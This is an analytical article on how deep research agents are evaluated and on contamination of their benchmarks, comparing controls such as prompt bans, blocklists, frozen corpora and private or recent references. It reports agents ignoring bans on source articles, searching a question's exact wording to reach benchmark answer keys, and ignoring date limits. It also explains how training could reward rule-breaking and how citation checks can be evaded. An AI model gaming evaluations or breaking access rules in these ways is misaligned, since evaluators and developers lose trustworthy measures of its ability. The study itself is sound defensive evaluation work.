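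Most searches also took more turns on the recent questions than on BrowseComp. The agents finished a distinct cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer, and that cluster largely disappeared on the recent questions.

The recent questions don't seem to be harder, because people solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. But memory may not explain the whole drop in scores. BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web, so new questions remove retrieval leakage as well as recall. All the agents also used the same search service, which may cover recent, obscure pages poorly. If memory were the main cause, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have dropped most. Across the six models in the table, the rank correlation between closed-book score and drop is about 0.66, which fits that explanation but could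 easily be chance with so few models. MiniMax answered almost twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score dropped slightly less.

### Why ADRA-Bank's checks don't rule out recall

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for leakage in *ADRA-Bank*, a benchmark closer to report writing. Its 200 tasks come from academic papers in ten fields. For each paper, experts wrote a research question and 15 to 20 statements, labelled true or false, for judging the agent's report. A retrieval score measures whether the agent found the right sources.

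In one check, Guo and colleagues added a publication-date limit to the prompt for OpenAI's agent. Retrieval accuracy went from 25.18% to 25.27%, and reasoning accuracy from 59.94% to 59.41%. They conclude that leakage had a negligible effect, but they were testing for leakage from later papers that might discuss the source paper's findings. The check was not designed to detect whether the model remembered the source paper.

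Accuracy also changed more on some types of task than it did on average. Reasoning accuracy fell by 4.1 points on tasks drawn from research papers and rose by 3.0 on tasks drawn from reviews. The baseline scores are identical to those for a 20-task sample used elsewhere in *ADRA-Bank*, so the check probably covered only those 20 tasks. With so few tasks, neither these changes nor the stable average means much.

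The second check is more relevant to recall. Guo and colleagues scored Google's agent separately on papers published after March 2025, which they say was after the model's release. Retrieval accuracy was 37.15% on these papers and 36.77% on the full set. Reasoning accuracy was 63.97% on these papers and 59.76% on the full set. If the agent had depended on remembering the papers, its scores should have been lower on the new ones.

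But the agent could find a paper online even if it didn't remember it. For the research-paper tasks, *ADRA-Bank* counts the source paper as the only correct source, so it rewards an agent for finding the reference it is scored against. Google's agent found it in 72% of those tasks. The newer papers may also have been easier to find, because the benchmark accepted only papers with at least ten citations, and a recent paper needs unusual attention to collect ten quickly. Guo and colleagues don't say how many of the papers were newer. The result is compatible with no recall, or with recall of the older papers and retrieval of the newer ones.

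A date limit in the prompt is a weak control for recall because it leaves the model's knowledge intact and only instructs the model not to use it. To comply, the model would have to identify when each fact became public. Studies of backtesting, in which a model predicts past events as if they had not yet happened, show that this often fails. *ExAnte* (2025) found that such instructions did little to stop models from naming later papers when asked for influential papers as of a given date. In *TEMPO* (2026), two Qwen models with a date limit in the prompt had leakage rates of 5.4% and 12.7% on a stock-ranking task, and directly cited closing prices from after the limit. If adding a date limit doesn't change a score, there may have been no leakage, or the model may have ignored the limit.

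### Three tests for a remembered report

An evaluator who suspects that a model remembers a particular reference report can first have the model write a closed-book report, without tools, and score it against the reference. A high score shows that the model knows much of the content, but not that it learned the content from that report. The evaluator can also score the same attempt against a second expert's report on the same question, published after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the model covers 26% of the facts in the first report and 18% of those in the second, the eight-point difference is a rough estimate of recall. The estimate is rough because the first report may contain more common knowledge.

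A low closed-book score doesn't rule out memorization either. A question is a poor prompt for recalling a document, and a model can produce much more of a text when the prompt includes more of it, as in the *Beloved* example. During a real task, search results may show the agent the report's title, abstract or opening lines, which could help it recall text it didn't produce in the closed-book test. The evaluator could add the report's first page to the prompt and ask for the rest, but if the model refused, the evaluator couldn't tell whether it remembered the report.

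Comparing scores on reports from before and after the knowledge cutoff avoids the need for a good prompt. Cooper and colleagues could do this cleanly for verbatim recall, because the expected result on unseen books was practically zero. Fact coverage has no such baseline, since a model that has never seen a report will still know some of its facts. Older and newer reports also cover different subjects, and newer subjects may be harder. Using two models with different cutoffs reduces this problem. Let *C*<sub>A</sub> be the closed-book coverage of the older model and *C*<sub>B</sub> that of the newer one. The excess is

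$$E = (C_B - C_A)_{\text{reports between the cutoffs}} - (C_B - C_A)_{\text{reports after both}}$$

If the newer model leads by 12 points on reports that only its training data could have included, and by 4 points on reports that neither model's training data could have included, the excess is 8 points. The subtraction removes the newer model's general advantage, but not the effect of everything else it learned from the intervening period. Its training data may have included the satellite studies and news stories behind the hydrologists' review, but not the review itself. A published cutoff can also be misleading if a draft of the report appeared earlier or if later training added newer material.

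The last test uses the agent's finished report. The evaluator lists the facts that appear in both this report and the reference report, then checks whether any page or search result the agent received contains them. If 24 facts match and the agent's sources contain 20 of them, the other four came from memory, inference or a source missing from the log. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a procedure that could help narrow this down. A language model searches for each claim and estimates the earliest date the public could have known it. If a fact first became public in the reference report and appears in none of the agent's sources, the agent most likely recalled it.

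This test can wrongly flag facts that the agent worked out itself, such as a total calculated from a table. It also misses facts that the agent remembered first and then confirmed with a search, because by the end a retrieved page supports them. To catch those, the evaluator has to check whether each fact appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in a retrieved page, as *LiveBrowseComp* did for search queries. That requires a record of the reasoning, which vendors of commercial agents may not provide. Even with a record, the check can miss remembered facts, because a model can use a fact without first writing it down.

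## Blocking the reference: instructions, blocklists and frozen corpora

An evaluator who scores reports against a public document can ask the agent not to open it, withhold credit when the agent uses it anyway, filter it out of the agent's tools, or replace the live web with a frozen corpus that leaves it out. These controls are listed from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones take more work or make the test less realistic. They address only retrieval leakage, since a model that remembers the reference report can reproduce it without web access.

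### Asking the agent not to look

Outsiders who test a commercial agent can often only instruct it, because the company runs the search tool. Li and colleagues tested mostly closed products on DeepResearch Bench II, so they put a list of blocked articles in the prompt. Their final statistics showed that the list did not fully keep agents away from the source articles. Agents in Wiki Live Challenge also ignored a ban on Wikipedia.

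Mercor, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark by Li and colleagues, writes that models are "explicitly forbidden from consulting" the source article and that they get credit only for rediscovering its findings independently. The ban doesn't guarantee independent rediscovery, because an agent may break the rule, or may obey it and still pick up the findings from a news story about the article.

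A written ban can make the forbidden article easier to find, because the prompt has to identify the article, and a title or address is an excellent search query. A title may also help a model recall text that the question alone would not bring out. Li and colleagues warn that the restriction may change how well the agent performs. For example, a cautious agent might avoid legitimate pages that resemble the banned one.

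An unenforced instruction not to use the reference is an especially poor safeguard when GRPO trains the agent on a score relative to that reference, because it reinforces rollouts that score higher by breaking the rule.

### Withholding credit afterwards

Li and colleagues also inspected the finished reports. When a report cited the source article and passed a rubric item, they excluded that item from the score and recorded a leak. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a slightly different rule in the benchmark's official evaluator, which gives an item a score of −1 if the supporting sentence cites a blocked article. The −1 could be a label for an excluded item or an actual deduction, and the difference matters for the report's total score.

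Suppose an agent passes 40 of 71 items, and cites the blocked article for 10 of them.

| Treatment of the 10 items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 40 / 71 | 56.3% |
| Removed from the total | 30 / 61 | 49.2% |
| Counted as failed | 30 / 71 | 42.3% |
| One point deducted for each | 20 / 71 | 28.2% |

If the agent could have passed 4 of the 10 copied items through its own research, its score without copying would be 34 out of 71, or 47.9%. Removing the copied items gives a score close to that, because this amounts to assuming that the agent would have passed them at the same rate as the rest. The score is too high when the copied items are harder than the rest. Counting them as failed makes the score too low if the agent could have passed any of them, and deducting points penalises the copying instead of estimating what the agent would have scored without it.

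A developer might still want the punishment in training. Let *d* be the chance that the grader notices when the agent copies an item that it would otherwise have failed. If a detected copy counts as a failure, copying earns 1 − *d* on average, which is never worse than the zero for leaving the item out. If a detected copy loses a point, copying earns

$$(1-d)\cdot 1 + d\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2d$$

and stops paying once *d* passes one half. But a check that looks only at citations gives the agent control over *d*. An agent that cites the works in the reference report's footnotes brings *d* close to zero, and the deduction then gives it a stronger reason to do so.

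A grader who reads the trajectory can catch agents that open the reference report and cite something else. But opening a leaked page doesn't establish that the agent used it. *Glasseek* describes a run on a question about when an African author worked as a probation officer. The agent guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for its exact wording and got back a dataset record with the answer. It had already found the same dates in independent sources. An evaluator who discarded every run that encountered a leak would discard this correct research too. Rerunning the task with the leaked page blocked is fairer, but the evaluator must control the agent's tools to do so.

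### Filtering the search tool and the page reader

Li and colleagues strongly recommend that teams with such control block certain search results or limit the addresses an agent can open. *Glasseek* does this for short-answer tests. Its agents have a search tool that returns the top ten Google results and a page reader that fetches a page's text. The page reader blocks known benchmark hosts, such as Hugging Face dataset pages and GitHub repositories, and any address that contains a benchmark's name. The search tool applies the same rules to both the agent's query and the results. *Glasseek* also restricts which files the agent can read and calls for running the agent's code in a sandbox. Without those limits, an agent might open a local answer file or write a program to download a blocked page.

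*Glasseek* uses two tests to measure how often agents leak without these filters. Keyword patterns flag any query or page request aimed at a benchmark's name or host. A judge model then checks whether the returned content closely matches the original question, which clears pages that only share a word with the benchmark. A run counts as leaked only if both tests flag it.

The table gives the results for five open models. The fifth column is the leakage rate multiplied by the fall in accuracy on the leaked runs.

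| Model | Leakage rate | Accuracy on leaked runs, filters off | Accuracy on leaked runs, filters on | Rate × fall (points) | Reported overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.50 | 2.7 |
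| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.05 | 5.1 |

The last two columns nearly agree because overall accuracy is a weighted average. With *p* as the leakage rate, accuracy before filtering is *p* *a*<sub>leak</sub> + (1 − *p*) *a*<sub>rest</sub>. If filtering changes only the leaked runs, the second term cancels, leaving

$$\text{overall drop} = p\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

This is the inflation formula from the short-answer studies. The percentages also correspond to whole numbers of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Agents-A1 appears to have leaked on 142 of them. It answered 130 of those correctly with the leaks and 66 without them. Apodex-mini leaked on 42 and lost only two correct answers without the leaks.

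The leakage rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many points a model loses. BigBang-V1 leaked more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost about the same number of points, because it could answer three-quarters of its leaked questions without help. Agents-A1 lost the most because it leaked often and could answer fewer than half of those questions on its own.

The near-perfect match may also be because *Glasseek* reran only the leaked questions and kept the old results for the rest. If so, the table can't show whether the filters hurt agents on other questions by blocking legitimate pages. The filters also change how *Glasseek*'s own 9B model ranks against Agents-A1. *Glasseek* lists 61.6% for its own model both with and without filters, while Agents-A1 falls from 63.4% to 58.3% when they are applied. *Glasseek* gives no leakage rate for its own model, so readers can't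 tell how often that model tried to reach leaked answers.

### What the rules miss and what they catch by mistake

The judge model sees only what matches the keyword patterns, so a leak that matches none of them goes uncounted. A search for a question's exact wording contains no benchmark name, so a filter can block it only by recognising where the results come from. In another of *Glasseek*'s cases, the agent opened an arXiv paper that used the question as a case study, with the correct answer and a description of how an earlier system had reached it. An arXiv paper's address doesn't show what its case studies contain, and blocking all of arXiv would cut a research agent off from much of the scientific literature.

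A broader blocklist interferes with more searches that would not have leaked an answer. The address patterns in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* flagged suspicious addresses for 994 of the 2,450 MedXpertQA questions, but the agent came across the answer to only 23. Across all six medical tests, they flagged addresses for 3,280 questions, and answers leaked for 618. The patterns were meant for detection, where a false alarm does little harm. An evaluator who used them as a blocklist would interfere with more than five questions for every leak prevented.

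*Glasseek*'s rules, Scale AI's block on Hugging Face and Anthropic's blocklist of known sources all suit short-answer tests, whose answers tend to be stored in datasets. A rule against dataset hosts would not stop an agent from finding a reference report published elsewhere, such as a review of sinking deltas on a journal's website.

### Why a report is harder to block than a dataset page

A published report can appear in many places and under different titles. The hydrologists' review might be on the journal's site, in a university repository, on an author's home page and on a preprint server under an earlier title. DeepResearch Bench II's source articles can spread especially easily, because the licences that let the builders adapt them also let anyone repost or translate them for non-commercial purposes.

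An evaluator can catch word-for-word copies by comparing each page with the reference report and withholding any page that shares long passages with it. This works on any site but misses translations, which share no passages with the original. Half of the tasks in DeepResearch Bench II are in Chinese and half in English, and an agent can search in either language, so the evaluator would have to compare meanings as well as words.

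Press summaries are harder still, because a journalist rewrites the report and keeps only part of it. Suppose a news story about the review contains 12 of its 80 facts. An agent that already has 30% coverage and takes all 12 would rise to

$$0.30 + \frac{12}{80}(1 - 0.30) = 0.405$$

if the 12 facts were a random selection. The real gain would probably be smaller, because journalists choose the headline findings and the agent is likely to know some of those already. Even so, a filter that blocked every copy of the review would leave part of the leak open.

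Later papers that quote the review raise a different problem. A paper on flood defences might cite the review's estimate of how fast one city is sinking and add a great deal of new work. Withholding that paper would deprive the agent of a legitimate source, but letting it through the filter would give the agent one of the 80 facts second-hand from the reference report.

*Glasseek*'s judge model would need a new task to catch any of these. It looks for pages that match the question, but a reference report need not contain the question, because a benchmark builder wrote the question after the report. An evaluator could instead have the judge count how many rubric items a page supports, but an independent review of the same subject might support 25 of 71 items while a press summary of the reference report supports eight. Any threshold low enough to block the summary would then also block the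 review.

Publication dates better distinguish independent pages from those derived from the reference report. A page older than the report can't be derived from it, unless its writer saw an early draft. If the search tool returned only pages published before the report, the filter would block the report itself, its later translations, the press coverage and the papers that quote it. It would also block every independent study published since. That loss is smaller in DeepResearch Bench II than elsewhere, because its tasks on fast-moving subjects specify the period the report should cover. The main weakness is that page dates are often missing or incomplete, as Scale AI's researchers found with their own date filter.

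### Facts that only the reference report contains

Blocking the review can lower an agent's score even if its research is good. If the hydrologists calculated 12 of their 80 facts themselves and nobody has repeated them, an agent that can't reach the review is unlikely to find those 12. Its highest realistic coverage is 68 out of 80, or 85%, and the evaluator may mistake the missing 15% for poor research.

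Experts for DeepResearch Bench II checked that its factual items rely only on publicly accessible data. The source article is itself public, so an item could pass this check even if its facts appear nowhere else.

The LongCat team at Meituan uses a more direct check on the training tasks it builds. For each factual item, a program searches for other sources, removes results from the article the task is based on, reads the remaining pages and decides whether they support the whole item. It marks fully supported items to keep, partly supported ones to revise and unsupported ones to drop. A task passes only when every remaining item is fully supported. Separate checks look for answers or excluded sources that have leaked into the task.

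The team notes that the search has a limited budget and can't prove that the web as a whole answers a question. The search may also count a press summary of the excluded article as an alternative source, so an item can pass the check even if every page that supports it is based on that article.

This check is especially useful in training. If no rollout can pass an item without the reference report, the item doesn't affect how rollouts rank as long as the filter works. If the filter fails once and a rollout finds the report, that rollout alone passes the item, and it is rewarded only for using the leak. Dropping such items removes the part of the rubric where copying has the greatest advantage over research.

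### Replacing the live web with a fixed collection

The builder of a frozen corpus chooses which documents go in, so there is no need for a filter that recognises every harmful page on the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test that combines BrowseComp questions with a fixed set of documents that people had verified. They said their aims were fairness and diagnosis, rather than preventing leakage. A commercial search service changes over time and its workings are hidden, so two teams that test the same agent may get different results without knowing why.

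With BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly and the open-source agent Search-R1 answered 3.86%. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a newer search model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, its accuracy rose to 70.1% and it made fewer searches. The questions, documents and agent stayed the same, so the 14.2-point gain came from the search model. That gain is nearly three times the largest drop in *Glasseek*'s audit. On the live web, a change in the search service could hide the effect of a leak of that size or be mistaken for it.

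Tests of survey writing go further and give the agent the experts' own sources. *STRUCTSURVEY* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) uses 33 surveys of language-processing research, published between 2018 and 2025. For each survey, the system could retrieve only the abstracts of papers that the survey cites. A survey doesn't cite itself, so this excludes the reference report, along with most work published after it. Pedinotti and Santus kept only surveys for which at least 70% of the cited papers were publicly available.

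This design isolates the skill of turning a known set of papers into a well-organised survey. Pedinotti and Santus compared two systems that differed only in how they retrieved and organised the abstracts. The system that extracted relations and categories from the abstracts recovered 2.9 points more of the words in the experts' surveys. Both systems had the same papers, so this gain could not have come from finding better ones.

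Restricting an agent to a corpus of only the cited papers also reveals every source the expert chose, and that choice is part of the reference report. An agent could cite everything in the corpus and score almost perfectly on citation recall. Pedinotti and Santus avoid this problem by comparing the wording and quality of the surveys instead. They acknowledge that their setting leaves out the errors an agent would make when searching an open collection.

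For SurGE, Su and colleagues put the papers cited by 205 expert surveys into a collection of 1,086,992 arXiv papers, represented by abstracts and other descriptive data. The surveys cite about 66 works each on average. The rest of the collection consists of related papers, found with keywords and titles from the surveys, and a random sample of computer science papers. An agent has to search this collection, which makes citation recall a meaningful measure again.

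Their account of building the corpus doesn't mention removing the 205 surveys. Searching arXiv for a survey's title would normally return that survey, so some of the reference reports may be in the collection. The damage would be limited, because the agent would see an abstract rather than the full survey and its bibliography. But freezing a corpus prevents leakage only if the builder also checks it for the reference reports and their copies.

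### The cost of leaving the live web

About 30% of the works that SurGE's experts cited were unavailable, mostly because they appeared in closed-access journals. The grader treats a citation to any paper outside the corpus as a hallucination and gives it zero, even if the paper is real and relevant. An agent trained on that score would learn to avoid citing good work that the corpus lacks.

A fixed collection also removes much of what makes web research difficult. On the live web, the agent has to cope with dead links, paywalls, advertising, outdated figures and several versions of the same document. It also has to judge whether an anonymous page is credible and decide when further searching is pointless. In a corpus containing only papers that experts cited, it never encounters an unreliable blog and rarely has to reject a document as irrelevant. Training on such a corpus could produce an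 agent that organises evidence well but trusts its sources too readily.

The loss is easier to accept in a test than in training. A test can measure one skill and leave the rest to other tests, but a trained agent will eventually have to work on the web. A developer could train mainly on a frozen corpus and then test the agent with new tasks on the filtered live web. If scores on the corpus rose while scores on the web stayed flat, the agent would be learning habits that don't carry over.

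### Is finding the report good research?

The most fundamental objection to all these controls is that an agent which finds an expert's report on the user's question has done its job. A city planner who asks why delta cities are sinking would want the hydrologists' review. A good researcher looks for existing reviews first, because they save weeks of work and contain judgments that a newcomer couldn't make. Blocking the review gives agents no credit for this skill and may penalise those that are good at it. ADRA-Bank instead treats the source paper as the correct thing to find in tasks drawn from research papers.

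*Glasseek* concedes part of this point, arguing that access to benchmark material may be acceptable in everyday use but compromises the validity of an evaluation. That argument was written for answer keys, which few users would ever need. It needs more support when the blocked document is a review that a user would want.

The support comes from how builders make the tests. Because they write each question from a published report, every question has an almost perfect report waiting on the web. Users' questions often don't. Suppose an agent's reports have an average quality of 0.75 when it finds a closely matching report and 0.30 when it has to do the research itself. If a share *s* of users' questions have such a report and the agent always finds it, the average quality its users receive is

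$$Q = 0.75\,s + 0.30\,(1-s)$$

When *s* is 10%, *Q* is 0.345, much closer to the result of a blocked test than an open one. When *s* is 70%, *Q* is 0.615, and the blocked test is more misleading than the open one. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what people use these agents for. A recent systematic review may well cover a doctor's question about a common treatment, but probably not a company's question about entering a new market.

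Even for users whose questions have a matching report, an open test scored against that report overstates how good the agent is. The coverage score compares the agent's report with the document the agent paraphrased, so agreeing with that document raises the score, even if the agent repeats its errors. A planner would benefit more from an agent that found the review, noticed that one of its estimates was out of date and corrected it, but the correction could lower the agent's fact coverage score.

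Blocking one reference report per task need not teach an agent to ignore reviews, because it can still find and use every other review on the subject. That risk is greater with broad bans such as the one in RubricAtlas, where Wang and colleagues barred agents from using other institutions' conclusions as evidence. An evaluator who wants to credit agents for finding expert work can test that skill separately, by leaving a strong review available and scoring the agent's report against criteria drawn from other sources. The agent then earns credit for finding the review and using it well, but no extra credit for paraphrasing it, because the review is not the answer key.

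## Keeping the reference unknown: private, recent and pooled references

A filter works only if it recognises every copy of a published report. A benchmark builder can avoid much of this filtering by using as the reference an unpublished report, a report too new to be in the model's training data, or a pool of reports, none of which contains the whole answer key.

### What a private reference costs

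Private references prevent both kinds of leakage, but published examples for research reports are hard to find. The closest examples cover professional work in general.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each has a brief, input files and a professional's finished work, which human graders compare with the agent's. The team has released 10 projects and keeps the other 230 private. On average, a project had taken the professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. But the team mostly bought existing work, paying freelancers an average of $41 per sample. At that price, the 550 samples it first collected cost about $22,500, or a little over $100 for each one that survived review.

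Old work is cheaper than commissioned work but harder to keep secret, because an earlier client may still have a copy. Mazeika and colleagues report that none of their project descriptions turn up in a search. Some of the finished work is online, though not in a form an agent could download and submit, and they use a blocklist for those cases. A written report would be more exposed, since an agent that finds the text can copy all of it.

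For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work and to supply the finished products. The average task takes 8.6 hours, and the team values it at $391 using median wages, which it says probably understate what such experienced people cost. The paper lists the prompts and input files for 220 tasks as the public release, but not the experts' finished work.

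These figures imply a wage of about $45 an hour. At that rate, a report that takes an expert 40 hours would cost about $1,800, and 100 of them about $180,000, before any review or grading. DeepResearch Bench II used about three hours of expert labour per task, worth about $140, because its reports already existed.

A developer can also commission a rubric without a report, so an agent has no report to find. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a deep research model on questions and rubrics from subject experts, rewarding it for covering the items the experts marked as helpful or required. ResearchRubrics needed nearly 28 hours of labour per task, so writing a good rubric by hand can still take most of a working week.

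### How a private report gets out

The most obvious way to leak the reference reports is to release them with the dataset. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends that builders control access to their benchmarks, keep them out of search engines and prohibit redistribution in their data agreements. Those measures help, but users reposted Humanity's Last Exam despite its access controls, and an agreement does not remove a copy that is already online.

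Scoring can also leak a reference report. In Wiki Live Challenge, every prompt to the judge model contains the full Wikipedia article, the agent's article and one of three groups of criteria. With 11 systems, that makes 33 prompts for each of the 100 Wikipedia articles, or 3,300 in total. The judge was Google's Gemini-2.5-pro, and Google's own agents were among the systems tested. This exposed nothing private because Wikipedia is public. But if the references had been private, the benchmark's builder would have sent each one 33 times to a company whose agents were being tested. The company's terms of service would determine whether that text could later enter training data.

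A builder can prevent this by running the judge on its own computers, probably with some loss of accuracy. The model that Wang and colleagues ran locally for Wiki Live Challenge agreed with human annotators on 72.31% of verdicts, about 11 points below Gemini. A larger open model reached 78.72%, and a builder with enough hardware could run that one privately too. The other option is to use human graders. In GDPval, an expert's first assessment of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average and cost an estimated $86. At that rate, grading 100 reports from each of 11 systems would cost about $95,000.

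Scores can also leak part of the answer key. Suppose a developer submits a report to a test with 71 rubric items per task, then resubmits it with one extra claim. If the task's score rises by 1.4 points, the claim matches an item. The test's builder can hide such changes by publishing only a rounded average over all tasks, because with 132 tasks a single item moves the average by about 0.01 points.

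That protection is not available in training, because every rollout needs its own reward, and repeated rewards can teach the model a report's main arguments. A developer therefore needs separate sets of private reports for training and testing.

### What outsiders can't check

With a private reference, outsiders can at best check the arithmetic behind the scores. They can't tell whether the expert made a mistake or whether an item is fair. For RubricAtlas, Wang and colleagues note that anyone with the judge's decisions and the code could recalculate the scores. To judge the agents' reports again, or to check whether the rubric reflects its sources, an outsider would also need the reports.

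Scores on GDPval's public tasks become hard to compare when outsiders use a different grading method. GDPval's main result comes from blind comparisons by experts. For outsiders, Patwardhan and colleagues provide an experimental automated grader that agrees with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) instead reports rubric scores for 201 of the 220 public tasks, omitting 19 that involve media such as audio and video. A reader can't compare that score directly with a win rate against experts, although both are called GDPval scores.

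Readers have even less information when a developer builds its own test. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives results on three public benchmarks and one in-house benchmark. Another laboratory can rerun the public benchmarks but cannot check the in-house result.

Mazeika and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing the code for their grading platform and the 10 sample projects, so outsiders can see how the grading works even though they can't reproduce the scores. A builder could also let an independent auditor inspect the private reports, or publish each set once it is no longer in use.

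### References newer than the model

A recent reference can be fully public. It only has to appear after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the test. If *c<sub>m</sub>* is the cutoff of model *m*, and *t<sub>R</sub>* is the date on which the reference report became public, the rule is

$$\max_m c_m < t_R < t_{\text{test}}$$

The first inequality rules out recall if no earlier draft was public and the stated cutoffs are accurate. The second describes the usual case, in which the report is already online when the agents start work, so they can still retrieve it.

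An early precedent is FreshWiki, a 2024 dataset by Shao and colleagues that uses Wikipedia articles to evaluate machine-written text. For Wiki Live Challenge, Wang and colleagues started with all the Wikipedia articles created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, of which 304 had already passed Good Article review. They excluded simple lists, ranked the rest by number of links to references and depth of structure, and kept 100.

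A new article can be about old facts. Even if the article on parasitic ants dates from 2025, a model could have learned much of the biology from earlier papers. This isn't leakage, since the model has not seen the reference, but it means that a recent reference doesn't force an agent to search. LiveBrowseComp's questions do, because each depends on a newly published fact.

The date rule also didn't stop agents from opening the articles. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites research arguing that the only durable fix for contamination is to keep building tests from material published after the models' cutoffs. It also warns that agents can retrieve answers from the live web even if a benchmark was uncontaminated when it was built. These tests therefore also need a filtered search tool or a frozen corpus.

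### How quickly recency runs out

A recent reference stops being safe once a model with a later training cutoff is released. If training data ends ten months before a model's release, and the Wiki Live Challenge articles are spread evenly over their nine months, all 100 would be safe for models released before January 1, 2026, about two weeks after the team collected the reference pages. Half would be safe for a model released in mid-May, and none for a model released after October 1. With a shorter gap between cutoff and release, the articles would stop being safe sooner.

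Expiry makes it hard to compare old and new agents. A builder who adds a model with a later cutoff needs newer references and has to rerun every older agent on them, which is impossible if a company has withdrawn the agent. Comparing scores from different editions is risky because the mix of subjects changes. On Wiki Live Challenge, agents won fewer than 20% of writing comparisons on average in history and mathematics but more than 40% in natural sciences. If a fifth of the articles moved from a subject where agents win 40% of comparisons to one where they win 20%, the average would fall by 4 points even if the agents stayed the same.

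Requiring recent references also limits the supply. Wang and colleagues found about 34 suitable Good Articles for each month of the period and acknowledge that cutoff dates restrict the benchmark to hundreds of articles. That is enough for a test, but a developer who trained on so few would have to repeat them often.

A live benchmark replaces its references regularly. Wang and colleagues plan to keep updating Wiki Live Challenge but give no schedule. Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) plan monthly editions of *DeepScholar-Bench*. In this benchmark, an agent receives the abstract of a new scientific paper and writes its related-work section, which describes earlier research. The related-work section in the original paper serves as the reference. *DeepScholar-Bench* describes two editions, one from June 2025 with 63 papers and one from November 2025 with 200.

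Patel and colleagues can renew their test with little effort because a program collects the papers and extracts the references. The program takes a paper only if its authors list it as accepted at a conference and it is still in its first version, so that no earlier version can have entered training data. The June edition starts with papers from April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4, the main open model in the study. Using the release date is safer than relying on a stated cutoff, but the builder still has to check the other models' cutoffs separately.

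Retrieval is a serious risk with this design. An abstract identifies its paper almost uniquely, so an agent that pastes the abstract into a search engine will probably find the paper and its related-work section, unless the search tool filters out the paper.

### Spreading the key over many reports

When a reference pools many reports, an agent can still find them, but each one helps it less. Each RubricAtlas rubric draws on 10 to 60 reports by brokers, with a median of 30, which analyse different firms, industries or policies but address similar questions. A language model matched the questions that recurred across reports, and a second model checked the matches. Wang and colleagues dropped most questions that fewer than three reports addressed and turned the rest into requirements that name no company or date.

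For oil and gas producers, for example, one question is which capabilities give a firm an advantage over its peers and whether the advantage can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports of this type address it, each about a different firm. A full answer identifies a capability and supports it with figures that a reader can check, compares the firm with named peers on the same measures, and discusses what could preserve or erode the advantage. An answer that uses an industry average instead of named peers gets no credit for the comparison. An agent can learn what to analyse from another firm's report, but it can't get the figures it needs there.

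The overall completeness score is a weighted average:

$$T = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_q w_q\,c_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

Here *c<sub>q</sub>* measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the agent's report answers question *q*. The weight *w<sub>q</sub>* is 10 if most reports of the type address the question and 20 if they don't. Any one report is likely to leave many of the questions with weight 20 unanswered.

When Wang and colleagues removed the support of the report behind each task, no agent's score moved by more than 0.27 points, and the ranking barely changed. But they recalculated the scores from the same judge decisions without rebuilding the rubrics, so the removed report may still have influenced the wording of the remaining questions. The test also doesn't measure what an agent would gain by copying that report.

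The published figures allow a rough estimate of that gain. The report behind a task typically addresses 57% of the questions for that type of task, mostly the common ones with the lower weight. A copy of the report would score only about 51 out of 100 even if it met every requirement on those questions, compared with 59.5 for the best agent. An agent could do better by adding the copied analyses to its own research. Agents score about 10 points higher on the questions that the source report addresses, so the best agent would average about 70 on them, and gaining the remaining 30 points would raise its total by about 15. The real gain would probably be smaller, since few reports would meet every requirement, and exposed runs in RubricAtlas showed no detectable gain. But on DeepResearch Bench II, copying could add 45 points or more.

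Pooling also makes the rankings less arbitrary. When Wang and colleagues scored agents only on the questions from one randomly chosen report per type, a different agent came first in 24% of draws. When they instead chose the same number of questions at random, this happened in 7% of draws. With three reports per type, the same agent always came first.

Huang and colleagues spread the key differently in DRBench Pro. Each task has about 306 rubric items, drawn from a tree of Wikipedia articles up to three links away from a main article. Only ten of the items concern the main article's own links, so an agent that copied that article would miss most of the key. A program builds everything without commissioned reports, but the whole key is on one website, and in one version of the test the agents search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Copying is limited because an agent must decide which of many hundreds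 of linked articles matter, and that work is fairly close to research.

### The limits of pooling

Pooling requires many comparable expert reports. In RubricAtlas, one report per type covers about half of the questions, three cover 79% and ten cover 96%. Wang and colleagues treat ten as a planning figure for their own data rather than a general rule. Brokers often write about oil producers, but there may be only two or three good reviews of sinking river deltas. A builder with 100 unrelated questions would need about 1,000 reports to have ten for each.

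The score also measures whether an analysis is present, not whether it is correct. An agent could name the wrong peers or invent the figures in a comparison and still meet the requirement. This matters most in training, where an agent could learn to produce every expected analysis without checking its facts. Wang and colleagues tried to assess the reasoning separately, using ten general rules about errors such as overstated causes. Their two judge models rarely agreed on which passages broke a rule. The median agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 on whether a required analysis was present. The team therefore leaves these results out of its scores.

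The table compares the three approaches.

| Reference | Route closed | Cost | Lifespan | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Retrieval and recall, as long as the report stays secret | About $1,800 for a report that takes a week, at GDPval's wage estimate | Indefinite in testing, shorter if a model trains on it repeatedly | Poor: outsiders can't see the reference |
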